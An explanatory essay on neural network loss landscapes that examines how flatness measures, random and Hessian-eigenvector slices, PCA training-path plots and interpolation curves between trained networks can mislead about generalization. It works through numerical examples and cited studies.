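# How far loss landscape pictures and flatness measures mislead about learned solutions

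## The loss, its minima and the case for flatness

The loss landscape of a neural network is its training loss as a function of its parameters. The parameters are the adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths or "weights", that determine the network's output for each input. A network may have a dozen of them or many billions. Each setting of the parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and the loss is the height of the landscape at that point. Researchers describe a trained network by the shape of this landscape around the point where training stopped. They plot it, look for low-loss paths from one network to another, and measure how fast the loss rises when the parameters change. Much of this work builds on an idea from the 1990s that a network in a broad, flat region of low loss should do better on new inputs than one at the bottom of a narrow pit.

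### Loss, gradient descent and curvature

Training begins with n examples, such as images with labels. For each example z, a loss function ℓ(θ; z) scores how badly the network with parameters θ predicts it, and the training loss is the average score:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + ℓ(θ; zₙ)]

People who use a network care about its average loss on fresh examples from the same source as its training data. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018) calls this the out-of-sample loss. Nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers estimate it on a test set kept out of training. A network generalizes if it does nearly as well on the test set as on its training data.

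The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step downhill, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. Averaging the gradient over every example at each step takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and smaller batches make it noisier. Many training recipes add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which pulls the weights towards zero.

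A minimum is a point from which every small move leaves the loss the same or higher. The slope there is zero, so the shape of the surface close by depends on curvature. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, records it. For a small move δ,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ

The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, as many as there are parameters, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. A step of length r in a direction of curvature c raises the loss by about ½cr². With r = 0.1, a curvature of 10 raises the loss by 0.05 and a curvature of 0.1 raises it by 0.0005. Loosely, a minimum is sharp if its curvatures are large and flat if they are small, but there are several ways to summarize a million eigenvalues in one number, and they may disagree. Training tends to stop short of an exact minimum, so "solution" is a safer word for any parameter setting with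 low training loss.

### Many solutions to the same data

Suppose a model predicts a fruit's ripeness as w₁ × redness + w₂ × softness, and redness and softness are always equal in the training data. One fruit scores 1 on both and has ripeness 1, and the other scores 2 on both and has ripeness 2. The training loss, measured as mean squared error, is 2.5(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data perfectly, so the minima form a straight valley. The Hessian is the same at every minimum, with curvature 10 across the valley and 0 along it.

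For a red but hard fruit, with redness 1 and softness 0, the weights (½, ½) predict ripeness 0.5 and the weights (1.5, −0.5) predict 1.5. The training data can't be used to tell which is right. Gradient descent can reach either pair of weights, depending on where it starts, because each step changes both weights by the same amount. From (0, 0) it reaches (½, ½), and from (1, −1) it reaches (1.5, −0.5). With a little weight decay, the second run would then move slowly along the valley and also end near (½, ½).

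In this model every parameter setting computes a different function. In deep networks, different settings can also compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, moves the network to a different point of the landscape but leaves its output for every input unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, call such settings observationally equivalent. Many mistakes come from confusing the landscape, which is a surface over parameters, with the function, which determines the network's behaviour.

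Real networks have many solutions that disagree as badly as the fruit models do. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained the same image classifier twice on photographs of house numbers, starting from the same initial weights. In one run they added a term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but on test images the normal one scored 97.1% and the sabotaged one 28.2%. The sabotaged solution was also much sharper, and observations like this are one reason the idea that flatter solutions generalize better persists.

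### The original argument

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays small and the network computes almost the same function throughout.

The first premise is that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to write down. Around a solution there is a largest box within which the network's outputs barely change, and weight i can move a distance Δᵢ in either direction before leaving it. The weight can be written down by repeatedly halving the range of values it could take, using one bit each time to record which half holds it, until the remaining range fits inside the box. If the range runs from −32 to 32 and Δᵢ is 1, this takes six bits. If Δᵢ is 1/1024, it takes sixteen, and ten extra bits per weight add up to ten million for a network with a million weights. Up to a constant, the total number of bits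 is the sum of −log Δᵢ over all the weights, or minus the logarithm of the box's volume.

The second premise, which comes from the minimum description length principle in statistics, is that functions with shorter descriptions overfit less. At most 2ᵏ functions can have k-bit descriptions. If the labels of 100 training examples were coin flips, any one function would match all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the chance that some function with a 50-bit description matches is at most 2⁻⁵⁰. A function that has a short description and fits the data therefore probably reflects a real pattern, provided that people chose the code for the descriptions before they saw the labels.

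The counting is sound, but the number of bits needed to specify the parameters may not be a fair measure of how simple the function is. Dinh and colleagues objected that sharpness depends on the coordinates chosen for the parameters. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledged that their argument also assumes that their prior belief about which functions are likely suits the problem, and that small errors in the data are more common than large ones. They noted that if all target functions were equally likely, no algorithm could expect to beat one that simply reduces training error.

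They also built a training method that looks for large boxes, and compared it with ordinary training on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points. No classifier could get below 9.27% error on it. Ten ordinary networks had error rates between 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained for flatness were between 0 and 0.25 points above it. The result is clear, but the problem is tiny. The method had also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the better networks were visibly simple without measuring a box, and the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from flatness itself.

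A different argument, now probably the more familiar one, concerns the test set. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) give the usual version in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. The test error surface is a slightly shifted copy of the training surface, so a minimum of the training loss lies a little away from the minimum of the test loss. If the shift is δ, this raises the test loss by about ½δᵀHδ, which is small in a wide basin and large in a narrow one. They plotted both surfaces for an image classifier and found them similar in shape but shifted. Averaging the weights from many late steps of SGD gave a more central point, often with slightly worse training loss but with clearly better test accuracy.

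The displacement argument assumes that the training and test loss surfaces have the same shape and that the displacement is about as large for sharp solutions as for flat ones. This is at least plausible when the test data come from the same source as the training data, but it can fail completely for other inputs. In the fruit example, adding red, hard fruits to the test set makes the test loss curved along the direction in which the training loss is flat.

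### Large batches and sharp minima

The idea drew new attention when Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, connected it to a practical problem. Engineers wanted large batches because many processors can share the work of each step, but networks trained with them did worse on test data. Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. They then looked for the highest loss they could find in a small box around each solution, where each weight w could move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1). They defined sharpness as the rise from the solution's loss to that highest loss, divided by one plus the solution's loss, times 100.

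| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
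| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

In all six cases the large-batch solution was sharper and did worse, although the loss around it rose steeply in only about 5% of directions. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise of small batches pushes the parameters out of narrow basins until they reach one too wide to leave. Consistent with this, they found in a follow-up experiment that switching from small to large batches partway through training did no harm if the switch came late enough, apparently after the small batches had found a wide basin.

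The changes in sharpness and accuracy in the table match less well in size than in direction. On MNIST, sharpness rose about 170-fold with a drop of 0.2 points in accuracy, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network lost three points with a ninefold rise. Another result from the same paper counts against the claim that sharpness causes the lower accuracy. When the training images also included shifted, rotated and mirrored copies, the large-batch networks were roughly as accurate as the small-batch ones, and their average accuracy was higher on two of four tasks, yet they remained sharp (between 104 and 468 on the same scale).

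Researchers soon offered other explanations for the accuracy gap. One was that large batches mean fewer steps for the same number of passes over the data. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) gave large-batch runs as many steps as small-batch runs and adjusted the learning rate and one normalization layer, and the gap vanished. Flatness could still matter, since reaching a wide basin may take more steps, but batch size itself is an unlikely cause. Shallue and colleagues noted that Keskar and colleagues had used the same learning rate for both batch sizes. They added that Keskar's networks used batch normalization, which rescales signals by averages over the batch, so changing the batch size presumably changed the training objective too. Shallue and colleagues trained 168,160 models, tuning separately at each batch size, and found no evidence that larger batches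 necessarily hurt accuracy.

Recent measurements confirm the first half of the original finding, that smaller batches lead to flatter regions. Training settings should control sharpness because, in a direction of curvature c, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. Once c exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), a convolutional network trained with 2/η = 200 settled at a largest curvature of about 202 under gradient descent on the full dataset and about 131 under SGD with batches of 50.

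The link to test error has held up less consistently. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, again found that small batches gave flatter solutions with better test accuracy. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that on MNIST, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 multiplied its measure of sharpness by about 185, while test accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, sharpness also rose with batch size, but the intermediate size of 128 worked best, and the runs with batches of 32 had not converged after 30 epochs.

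The case for flatness may not apply to language models, because most of them see each piece of training text about once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) found that noisy small-batch runs ended at a better loss when data was repeated, but that larger batches did better in a single pass when compared at the same number of steps. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tried batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 on a small language model, and every optimizer did best at the smallest. This is compatible with the earlier result because they held the amount of text fixed, which gave small batches more steps. They attribute the benefit to easier optimization and suspect that language models stop training far from convergence, in which case there may be no minimum nearby to call flat or sharp.

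### Three kinds of prediction

The statement "flat solutions generalize" combines several claims that need separate tests. Keskar and colleagues tested the claim that some measure of the landscape can rank trained networks by test error. The test is to order networks with similar training loss by that measure and check whether the order matches their error on held-out data from the same source. The measure has to work across networks that differ for many reasons, not just because of batch size.

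We can infer little from test error about **out-of-distribution behaviour**, which is what a trained model does on inputs of a kind absent from its training data. The fruit models would all score perfectly on a test set in which redness and softness agree. They also have the same Hessian, so no measure computed from its eigenvalues could distinguish the model that outputs 0.5 for the red, hard fruit from the one that outputs 1.5.

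The remaining claim, about **selection among equal-loss solutions**, is that flatness predicts which solution training will reach when several fit the data equally well. Fan and colleagues separate this from the claim about test error, and their experiments show why. They trained one digit classifier on 60 images and another on 60,000, then examined both on the loss surface of the 60 images, where each counts as a solution. The network trained on 60 images was flatter, and it is the kind that training on 60 images finds, so flatness predicted selection correctly. It did not predict test accuracy, which was around 67% for the flatter network and almost 98% for the sharper one.

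## What two-dimensional pictures of the loss show

The fruit model has only two weights, so its whole landscape, a straight valley, fits in one drawing. A network with a million weights has a million-dimensional landscape, and a drawing can show only a two-dimensional slice of it. Every height in the slice is a true value of the loss, but the slice can mislead people who use it to draw conclusions about the other 999,998 dimensions.

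### Drawing a slice

To draw a slice, start from the parameters θ* of a trained network and choose two directions, δ and η. Each direction is a list of numbers, one per parameter. For a pair of coordinates α and β, add α times the first direction and β times the second to the parameters, run the altered network on the training data, and record its loss:

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη)

A grid of 51 values of α by 51 values of β takes 2,601 such evaluations. Plotting software turns them into a surface or a contour map with the trained network at the centre.

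The simplest directions change one parameter each. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) varies two parameters of a nine-parameter network and holds the other seven at their best values. The network has only four training examples, and near the solution the loss takes a few almost discrete values. One of these is 0.5, where the network gets two of the four examples right. Nine parameters make 36 pairs, few enough to look at every such cross-section, but a million parameters make about 500 billion. Researchers therefore usually fill δ and η with random numbers from a bell curve, so that each direction changes all the parameters at once.

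### Filter normalization

When the loss is plotted along random directions, the size of the weights can distort the picture. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights that enter such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights that leave it by 10 keeps the network's output the same, but changes how the network responds to a nudge of fixed size to its weights.

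Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by b, applies a ReLU, and multiplies the result by a. Its one training example has input 1 and target 1, so for positive b the loss is (ab − 1)². The network computes the same function, with zero loss, whether a = 1 and b = 1 or a = 10 and b = 0.1. Adding 0.1 to b raises the loss to 0.01 in the first case and to 1 in the second, so the second looks a hundred times steeper.

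Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, proposed a correction that many later papers adopted. They treat the weights that feed one unit as a group, called a filter. In a convolutional network, a filter is a small pattern detector that slides across the image. They draw a random direction d and then stretch or shrink each filter's part of it to the length of that filter in the trained network:

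d_{i,j} ← (d_{i,j} / ‖d_{i,j}‖) · ‖θ_{i,j}‖

Here i is the layer, j is the filter within it, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A step of α = 0.1 now changes every filter by a tenth of its length. In the tiny example, b moves by 0.1 in the first network and by 0.01 in the second. This removes the false difference, since the loss rises to 0.01 in both.

The distortion can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and of 8,192, and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. With weight decay, the large-batch solution looked flatter, although small batches still gave better test accuracy. Small batches mean more updates per pass over the data, so weight decay shrank the small-batch weights more.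 A change of fixed size affects the loss more when the weights are small, so the small-batch solution looked sharper. In filter-normalized plots, the large-batch solutions were again sharper, in line with their higher test error, but the differences were subtle.

### Pictures with and without skip connections

Li and colleagues then used the method to compare networks with and without skip connections. A skip connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. Networks with these connections, called ResNets, can be very deep and still train well. Li and colleagues trained ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10, along with copies that had no skip connections.

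At 20 layers, the networks with and without skip connections looked much alike, with smooth contours around the solution. At 56 layers, the network without skip connections had twisted contours and large regions where the downhill direction did not point towards the centre. At 110 layers, its loss rose steeply on all sides. With skip connections, the innermost contour kept almost the same shape and width from 20 layers to 110. Adding more filters per layer also made the contours smoother.

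They suggest that skip connections help because training may start inside the smooth central bowl and never meet the rough terrain around it. A network with random initial weights usually has a loss below 2.5, and in the smooth pictures the bowl rises to 4 or more. In the rough pictures the bowl is shallower. They also could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections, which fits this explanation. The explanation is plausible, but the pictures can't confirm it because a random plane through the solution almost never contains the point where training started.

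Networks with flatter-looking solutions also had lower test error. This is weak evidence about the effect of flatness, because the networks with rough landscapes did worse on the training data too, and that poorer fit could explain their higher test error.

### What a random slice averages away

The Hessian determines what a slice looks like close to its centre. Let u be a random direction of length 1, let λ₁, …, λ_N be the Hessian's eigenvalues, and let cᵢ be the component of u along the i-th eigenvector. The curvature along u is

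uᵀHu = λ₁c₁² + … + λ_N c_N²

The squares cᵢ² add up to 1 because u has length 1. A random direction favours no eigenvector over another, so each square averages 1/N. The expected curvature is therefore

E[uᵀHu] = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)/N = tr(H)/N

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues. A longer version of the same calculation gives the spread. The standard deviation of the curvature along u is √(2/(N + 2)) times the standard deviation of the eigenvalues, which is tiny when N is large.

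Suppose a network has a million parameters, and its loss has a curvature of +1 along 600,000 perpendicular directions and −1 along the other 400,000. These curvatures have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.98. The curvature along a random direction also averages 0.2, but its standard deviation is only about 0.0014, so it would have to be more than 140 standard deviations below average to be negative. A picture drawn along two random directions would therefore look like a nearly perfect round bowl, even though the loss curves downwards along 400,000 perpendicular directions at that point.

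Filter normalization doesn't help with this, because it only changes how much each weight counts in the average. The formula also applies only near the centre. At α = 1 in a filter-normalized plot, every filter has moved by its own full length, so the edges of the picture show the loss of badly scrambled networks.

A saddle is a point where the slope is zero and the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, derived the trace result and measured how often saddles look like something else in random slices. They built a mathematical saddle with 1,000 curvatures of +1 and 800 of −1 and sliced it in 10,000 random planes. About 0.5% of the slices looked like saddles, and the rest looked like minima.

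Random slices represent a saddle more accurately when its upward and downward curvatures balance. Even so, Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, report that about 30% of slices misrepresented a saddle with 500 upward and 500 downward curvatures. Averaging the slices before measuring their curvature made this saddle look flat. They advise against using flatness in a random slice to judge how well a network generalizes, since large curvatures of opposite sign may have cancelled.

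### Slicing along the Hessian's eigenvectors

Böttcher and Wheeler instead choose the plane spanned by two eigenvectors of the Hessian, the one with the largest positive curvature and the one with the most negative. For the 56-layer ResNet, which has 855,770 parameters, the full Hessian would have over 700 billion entries, but finding these eigenvectors doesn't require constructing it. Software can multiply the Hessian by any vector v by taking the gradient of ∇L(θ)·v, and an algorithm that repeats such products finds the two eigenvectors.

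The ResNet had reached 100% accuracy on its training data, and random slices showed it at the bottom of a bowl. Böttcher and Wheeler found that its largest curvature was 5,007.9 and its most negative was −16.4, so the slice along the two corresponding eigenvectors was a saddle. The trace formula explains why random slices did not show the saddle. Along a random direction of length 1, the largest curvature adds on average only 5,007.9/855,770, or about 0.006, and the most negative subtracts about 0.00002.

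Moving a short way along the downward direction cut the training loss of DenseNet-121, an image classifier with about seven million parameters, more than tenfold, but the test loss there was large. A 2024 chapter by Böttcher and Wheeler reports a smaller effect in two small networks that learned a wavy curve from 50 points. Moving along the downward direction lowered the training loss by 9% in one network and 26% in the other, and the test loss by 1% and 6%. In all these networks, a random slice would have made it look as if no nearby point had a lower training loss.

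Eigenvector slices also leave out a great deal. The ResNet picture covers only two of 855,770 directions, and its centre would look the same whether the loss had negative curvature along one eigenvector or 100,000. It also shows more extreme curvature than most directions have. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) plots slices of the loss for a 2,181-parameter network. The loss has clear structure in a plane among the three directions that the training data determine most tightly, but it is constant in a plane among the 2,000 least determined directions. A reader could therefore call the same solution sharp or perfectly flat, depending on which slice they saw.

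Böttcher and Wheeler point out that changing the coordinates that describe a network can change the curvatures of its loss. This affects slices along the Hessian's eigenvectors as well as the raw Hessian.

### Smooth pictures and rough pictures

A landscape is ill-conditioned if it is far steeper in some directions than in others. Gradient descent is slow there because the steep directions limit the step size and the shallow ones need large steps. The condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest, measures this difference in steepness. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) studies how ill-conditioning appears in random slices. The paper is about controlling simulated bodies, but the geometry is the same.

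Random two-dimensional slices of the loss understate ill-conditioning. If 1,000 of a million curvatures are 200 and the rest are 0, the condition number is infinite, yet the curvature along a random direction is 0.2 ± 0.009, so the contours of a random slice are close to circles. Slices are more accurate when very few curvatures are non-zero. With only one, every random slice shows a valley, curved in one direction and flat in the other.

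Random slices also miss other minima. Hämäläinen and colleagues used a test function with two optima that get further apart as the number of dimensions grows. In a slice centred on one optimum, the other gradually disappears, because the plane passes further from it.

Errors in the other direction are much rarer. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, the curvatures in a slice lie between the smallest and largest curvatures of the full landscape, so the contours around a minimum can't look more stretched than the landscape is. Any slice of a convex surface, one that is bowl-shaped throughout, is also convex, so if a slice is bumpy, the full surface isn't convex. Hämäläinen and colleagues use the terms of medical testing to say that random slices have low sensitivity and high specificity.

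A plane can cut a curved valley twice, and the picture then shows two minima where there is one valley. For example, the function (x² + y² − 1)² has a ring of minima at distance 1 from the origin. A cut along y = 0 shows two minima with a barrier of height 1 between them, although the function stays at its minimum all the way around the ring from one to the other.

By this standard, the rough pictures of deep networks without skip connections are good evidence of non-convexity, but the smooth pictures are weaker evidence of convexity. Li and colleagues knew this, so they computed the most negative and most positive curvatures at each point of their pictures. In the smooth regions the negative curvatures were relatively small, less than 1% of the size of the positive ones across much of a DenseNet's picture. The ratio was nearly 6% in Böttcher and Wheeler's DenseNet-121. These ratios don't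 measure how many directions curve downwards.

Papers still use random slices, which show some features more reliably than others. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) examines the loss of networks that learn to solve differential equations, using nine random planes at each point. Around a random starting point, the slices contain saddles, which are real features of the loss. Around the solution, the loss looks convex, smooth and well-conditioned. This is evidence that the average curvature is positive, but random slices are most likely to overstate good conditioning.

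*Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025), which is about generating the motion of people handling objects, offers a random slice of the loss as a qualitative sign of whether a problem is easy, with a smooth basin, or harder, with narrow valleys. Narrow valleys in the picture would be evidence of a harder problem, but a smooth basin could appear with either kind.

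*Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of networks built from logic gates, uses random directions with a total length of 1 and does not adjust them for individual filters. In a network with a million parameters, moving one unit along such a direction changes a typical parameter by about 0.001. That is enough to examine how smooth the loss is very close to a solution. Comparing the steepness of two networks this way is less reliable, since one may look steeper just because its weights are smaller.

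All this assumes that people choose the plane at random or by a fixed rule. If they instead search for a plane that shows a particular pattern, they can find almost any pattern. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a search for planes in which the loss of an image classifier formed a chosen pattern, and the search found every pattern of adequate size. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern*, proved that this holds for any smooth pattern and any dataset if the network is deep and wide enough. These patterns are real features of the landscape, but we can't infer from them what is typical of it.

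### Pictures of training paths

Many pictures also show the path that training took. Random directions don't work for plotting it. In a million dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given one is typically about 0.0008, so the whole path shrinks almost to a point.

Li and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) instead. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They saved the parameters after every epoch (one pass over the training data) and subtracted the final parameters from each saved set. They used the first two principal components of these differences as axes and drew the training path over the loss contours. These two components accounted for 40% to 90% of the variation. They concluded that training paths are very low-dimensional, which they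 thought fitted the wide, nearly convex basins in their other pictures.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the same procedure gives for a random walk, where there is no loss and each step is independent of the last. For a long walk in a space with far more dimensions than steps, they proved that the k-th component holds a share of the variance equal to

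6/(π²k²)

The first component accounts for about 61% of the variance and the second for about 15%. Together they account for 76%, which the paper rounds to 80%, and the first twelve account for about 95%. The path also looks smooth. Plotted against time, the first component is half a cosine wave and the second is a full one, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

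This happens even though the process has no direction, because random steps in a space with so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. The squared distance between two points on the walk is then proportional to the number of steps between them. The largest variation is the slow separation of early points from late ones, which PCA captures. The jitter spreads over thousands of other directions that the picture leaves out.

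The random walk's 76% lies inside the range that Li and colleagues reported, so we should expect a smooth path with most of its variance in two components whether or not the loss has guided it. This doesn't show that training is a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also tracked a 50-layer ResNet with about 25 million parameters. Its variances matched a random walk's except that the first component was larger, particularly late in training, which suggests a steady drift in one direction. This excess over the random walk, rather than the raw percentage, is evidence about training.

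They also argue that in a bowl with unequal curvatures, random motion spreads furthest along the flattest directions, so these directions dominate the PCA plane. If training noise behaves this way, the contours plotted behind a training path will tend to look gentler than the landscape in general.

Recent path pictures need the same comparison with a random walk. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the training of critics, networks that estimate the future cost of a controller's actions. One controller learned to balance a pole on a cart, and the other failed to stabilize a spacecraft. The first two components held 95.6% of the variance for the cart-pole critic and 90.1% for the spacecraft critic. Both figures are above the 76% expected from a random walk, but the cart-pole critic had only a few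 dozen weights and 100 saved points, so the formula behind that 76% is a rough guide at best. Simulated random walks of the same size would make a better baseline. In the spacecraft run, the first component alone held 81.7%, and Liu and colleagues suggest that updates dominated by one direction may have driven the divergence. That share is less striking given that the first component held 69.9% for the cart-pole critic and would hold 61% for a pure random walk.

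The same study shows that a flat picture can accompany a bad result. On its measure of sharpness in the plane, the successful controller scored 7.95 and the failed one 0.27. The failed controller also had the larger low-loss area, and Liu and colleagues say that a large area of this kind doesn't imply a robust solution. Two runs on different tasks can't establish a general link between flatness and performance.

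*Quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons exhibit less fragmented loss landscapes* (2026) uses a different plane for spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. The first axis runs from the initial parameters to the final ones. The second is the perpendicular direction in which the training path varies most. This plane contains both ends of training, so it can support claims about the loss between them, and breaks in the surface there are real. The shape of the path is less informative because both ends lie on the first axis by construction, so the path has to leave that axis and come back.

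### What a picture is good for

Even a complete picture of the loss, like the drawing of the fruit model's valley, would not show how a network behaves on new kinds of input. A plot of some behaviour, such as how often a language model refuses harmful requests, would at least show the behaviour directly.

Pictures are more useful for finding out why training is difficult. Hämäläinen and colleagues compared two ways of making a simulated humanoid walk. One optimized a list of movements directly, and the other trained a neural network to choose them. As the planning period grew from one second to ten, the slices for the movement lists became noisier and their optima narrower, while the slices for the neural network barely changed. This matched the optimization runs, where the neural network did far better at ten seconds, although it had over two million parameters and the longest movement list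 had 5,850. The pictures weren't reliable in detail, though. Smoothing the movement lists made the slices look slightly better but led to slightly lower rewards.

Random slices can also be used to estimate the trace of the Hessian, because their average curvature depends on it. Böttcher and Wheeler did this by fitting parabolas to many one-dimensional slices, without computing the Hessian itself. In their examples, with about 1,000 parameters, they needed between 1,000 and 10,000 slices to keep the error below about 4 for a true trace of 600.

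Someone whose network won't train can start by plotting a few filter-normalized slices of the loss, which takes little compute. If the slices are rough or badly stretched, the landscape is too, and changing the architecture or the starting weights is worth trying. If they are smooth, the next step is to compute the extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian.

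## What loss curves between two trained networks show

A slice centred on one solution can't show how that solution relates to another. To compare two trained networks with the same architecture, researchers plot the loss along the straight line between them. If their parameters are θ_A and θ_B, the points on the line are

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, for α from 0 to 1

This is linear interpolation. At α = ½, every weight is the average of its values in the two networks. If the loss rises on the way, there is a barrier between them. *BUMP* (2026) uses the standard measure of its height, for two networks with about the same loss:

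barrier = max L(θ(α)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

where the maximum is over all α. Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero. The fruit models (½, ½) and (1.5, −0.5) are linearly connected, because they lie in the same straight valley, yet they disagree about the red, hard fruit. So linearly connected networks don't always behave alike. Whether a barrier implies different behaviour is a harder question.

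### From the starting weights to the solution

The earliest of these plots showed the loss from a network's initial weights to its final ones. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, examined seven models. For most, the loss fell smoothly all the way, though one convolutional network had a low bump near the start. They concluded that training succeeds because "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize".

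A steady fall in loss along the straight line from a network's starting point to its solution is only indirect evidence about how training went, because training doesn't follow that line. The pattern is also less general than it first looked. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, found that on larger, more modern tasks the loss stays high until close to the solution. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, identified several training choices that break the steady fall. They also found that the fall appears between solutions and unrelated starting points, so it can't reveal much about the obstacles a particular run met.

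Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested whether the shape of the curve predicts test accuracy. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, changing one part of the training setup at a time. Starting from weights pretrained on a larger image collection made the loss fall steadily along the line and raised test accuracy. Training on fewer images also made the loss fall steadily, but lowered test accuracy. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the loss fell steadily in every run, but the most accurate networks had a weight decay of 0.0005, and their loss plateaued until just before the end. Among fixed learning rates, 0.01 gave the best accuracy, but the loss did not fall steadily as it did with 0.1 and 0.001.

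Another experiment used runs with a barrier on the line and restarted training from the top of the barrier. The new runs began at a higher loss than a random start, but they learned faster and reached higher test accuracy than the originals. High loss on the line is therefore a poor guide to where training will go badly.

### Curved paths between solutions

The straight line between two independently trained networks usually crosses a barrier of higher loss. Goodfellow and colleagues saw one, and for some years it was natural to picture the networks in separate valleys. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, report that midway between two trained copies of VGG-16, a convolutional network, test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, which is no better than guessing among its ten classes.

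As with the ring of minima in the previous section, a barrier on the straight line doesn't rule out a way around it. The tiny network from that section, with loss (ab − 1)², is another example. The settings (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) has a loss of about 0.32. The loss stays below 0.016 on a path with one bend, at (1, 1), and is exactly zero along the curve ab = 1.

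Garipov and colleagues searched for such bends in real networks. They connected two trained networks with a path of two straight segments, kept the networks fixed, and trained only the point where the segments meet. At each step they picked a random point on the path and moved the bend to lower the loss there. One bend was enough to keep training loss and test error nearly constant along the path in a range of architectures.

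Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found the same thing. Their method, borrowed from chemistry, stretches a chain of points between two solutions and pushes each point downhill at right angles to the chain. For a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.0008 at the solutions and 0.0046 at the highest point of the paths, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. Test error rose from 5.6% to 6.0%. Training loss rose more on harder data, from 0.043 to 0.298 for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

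These results contradicted the picture of trained networks sitting in isolated valleys. The existence of low-loss paths between solutions is called mode connectivity. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many trained networks.

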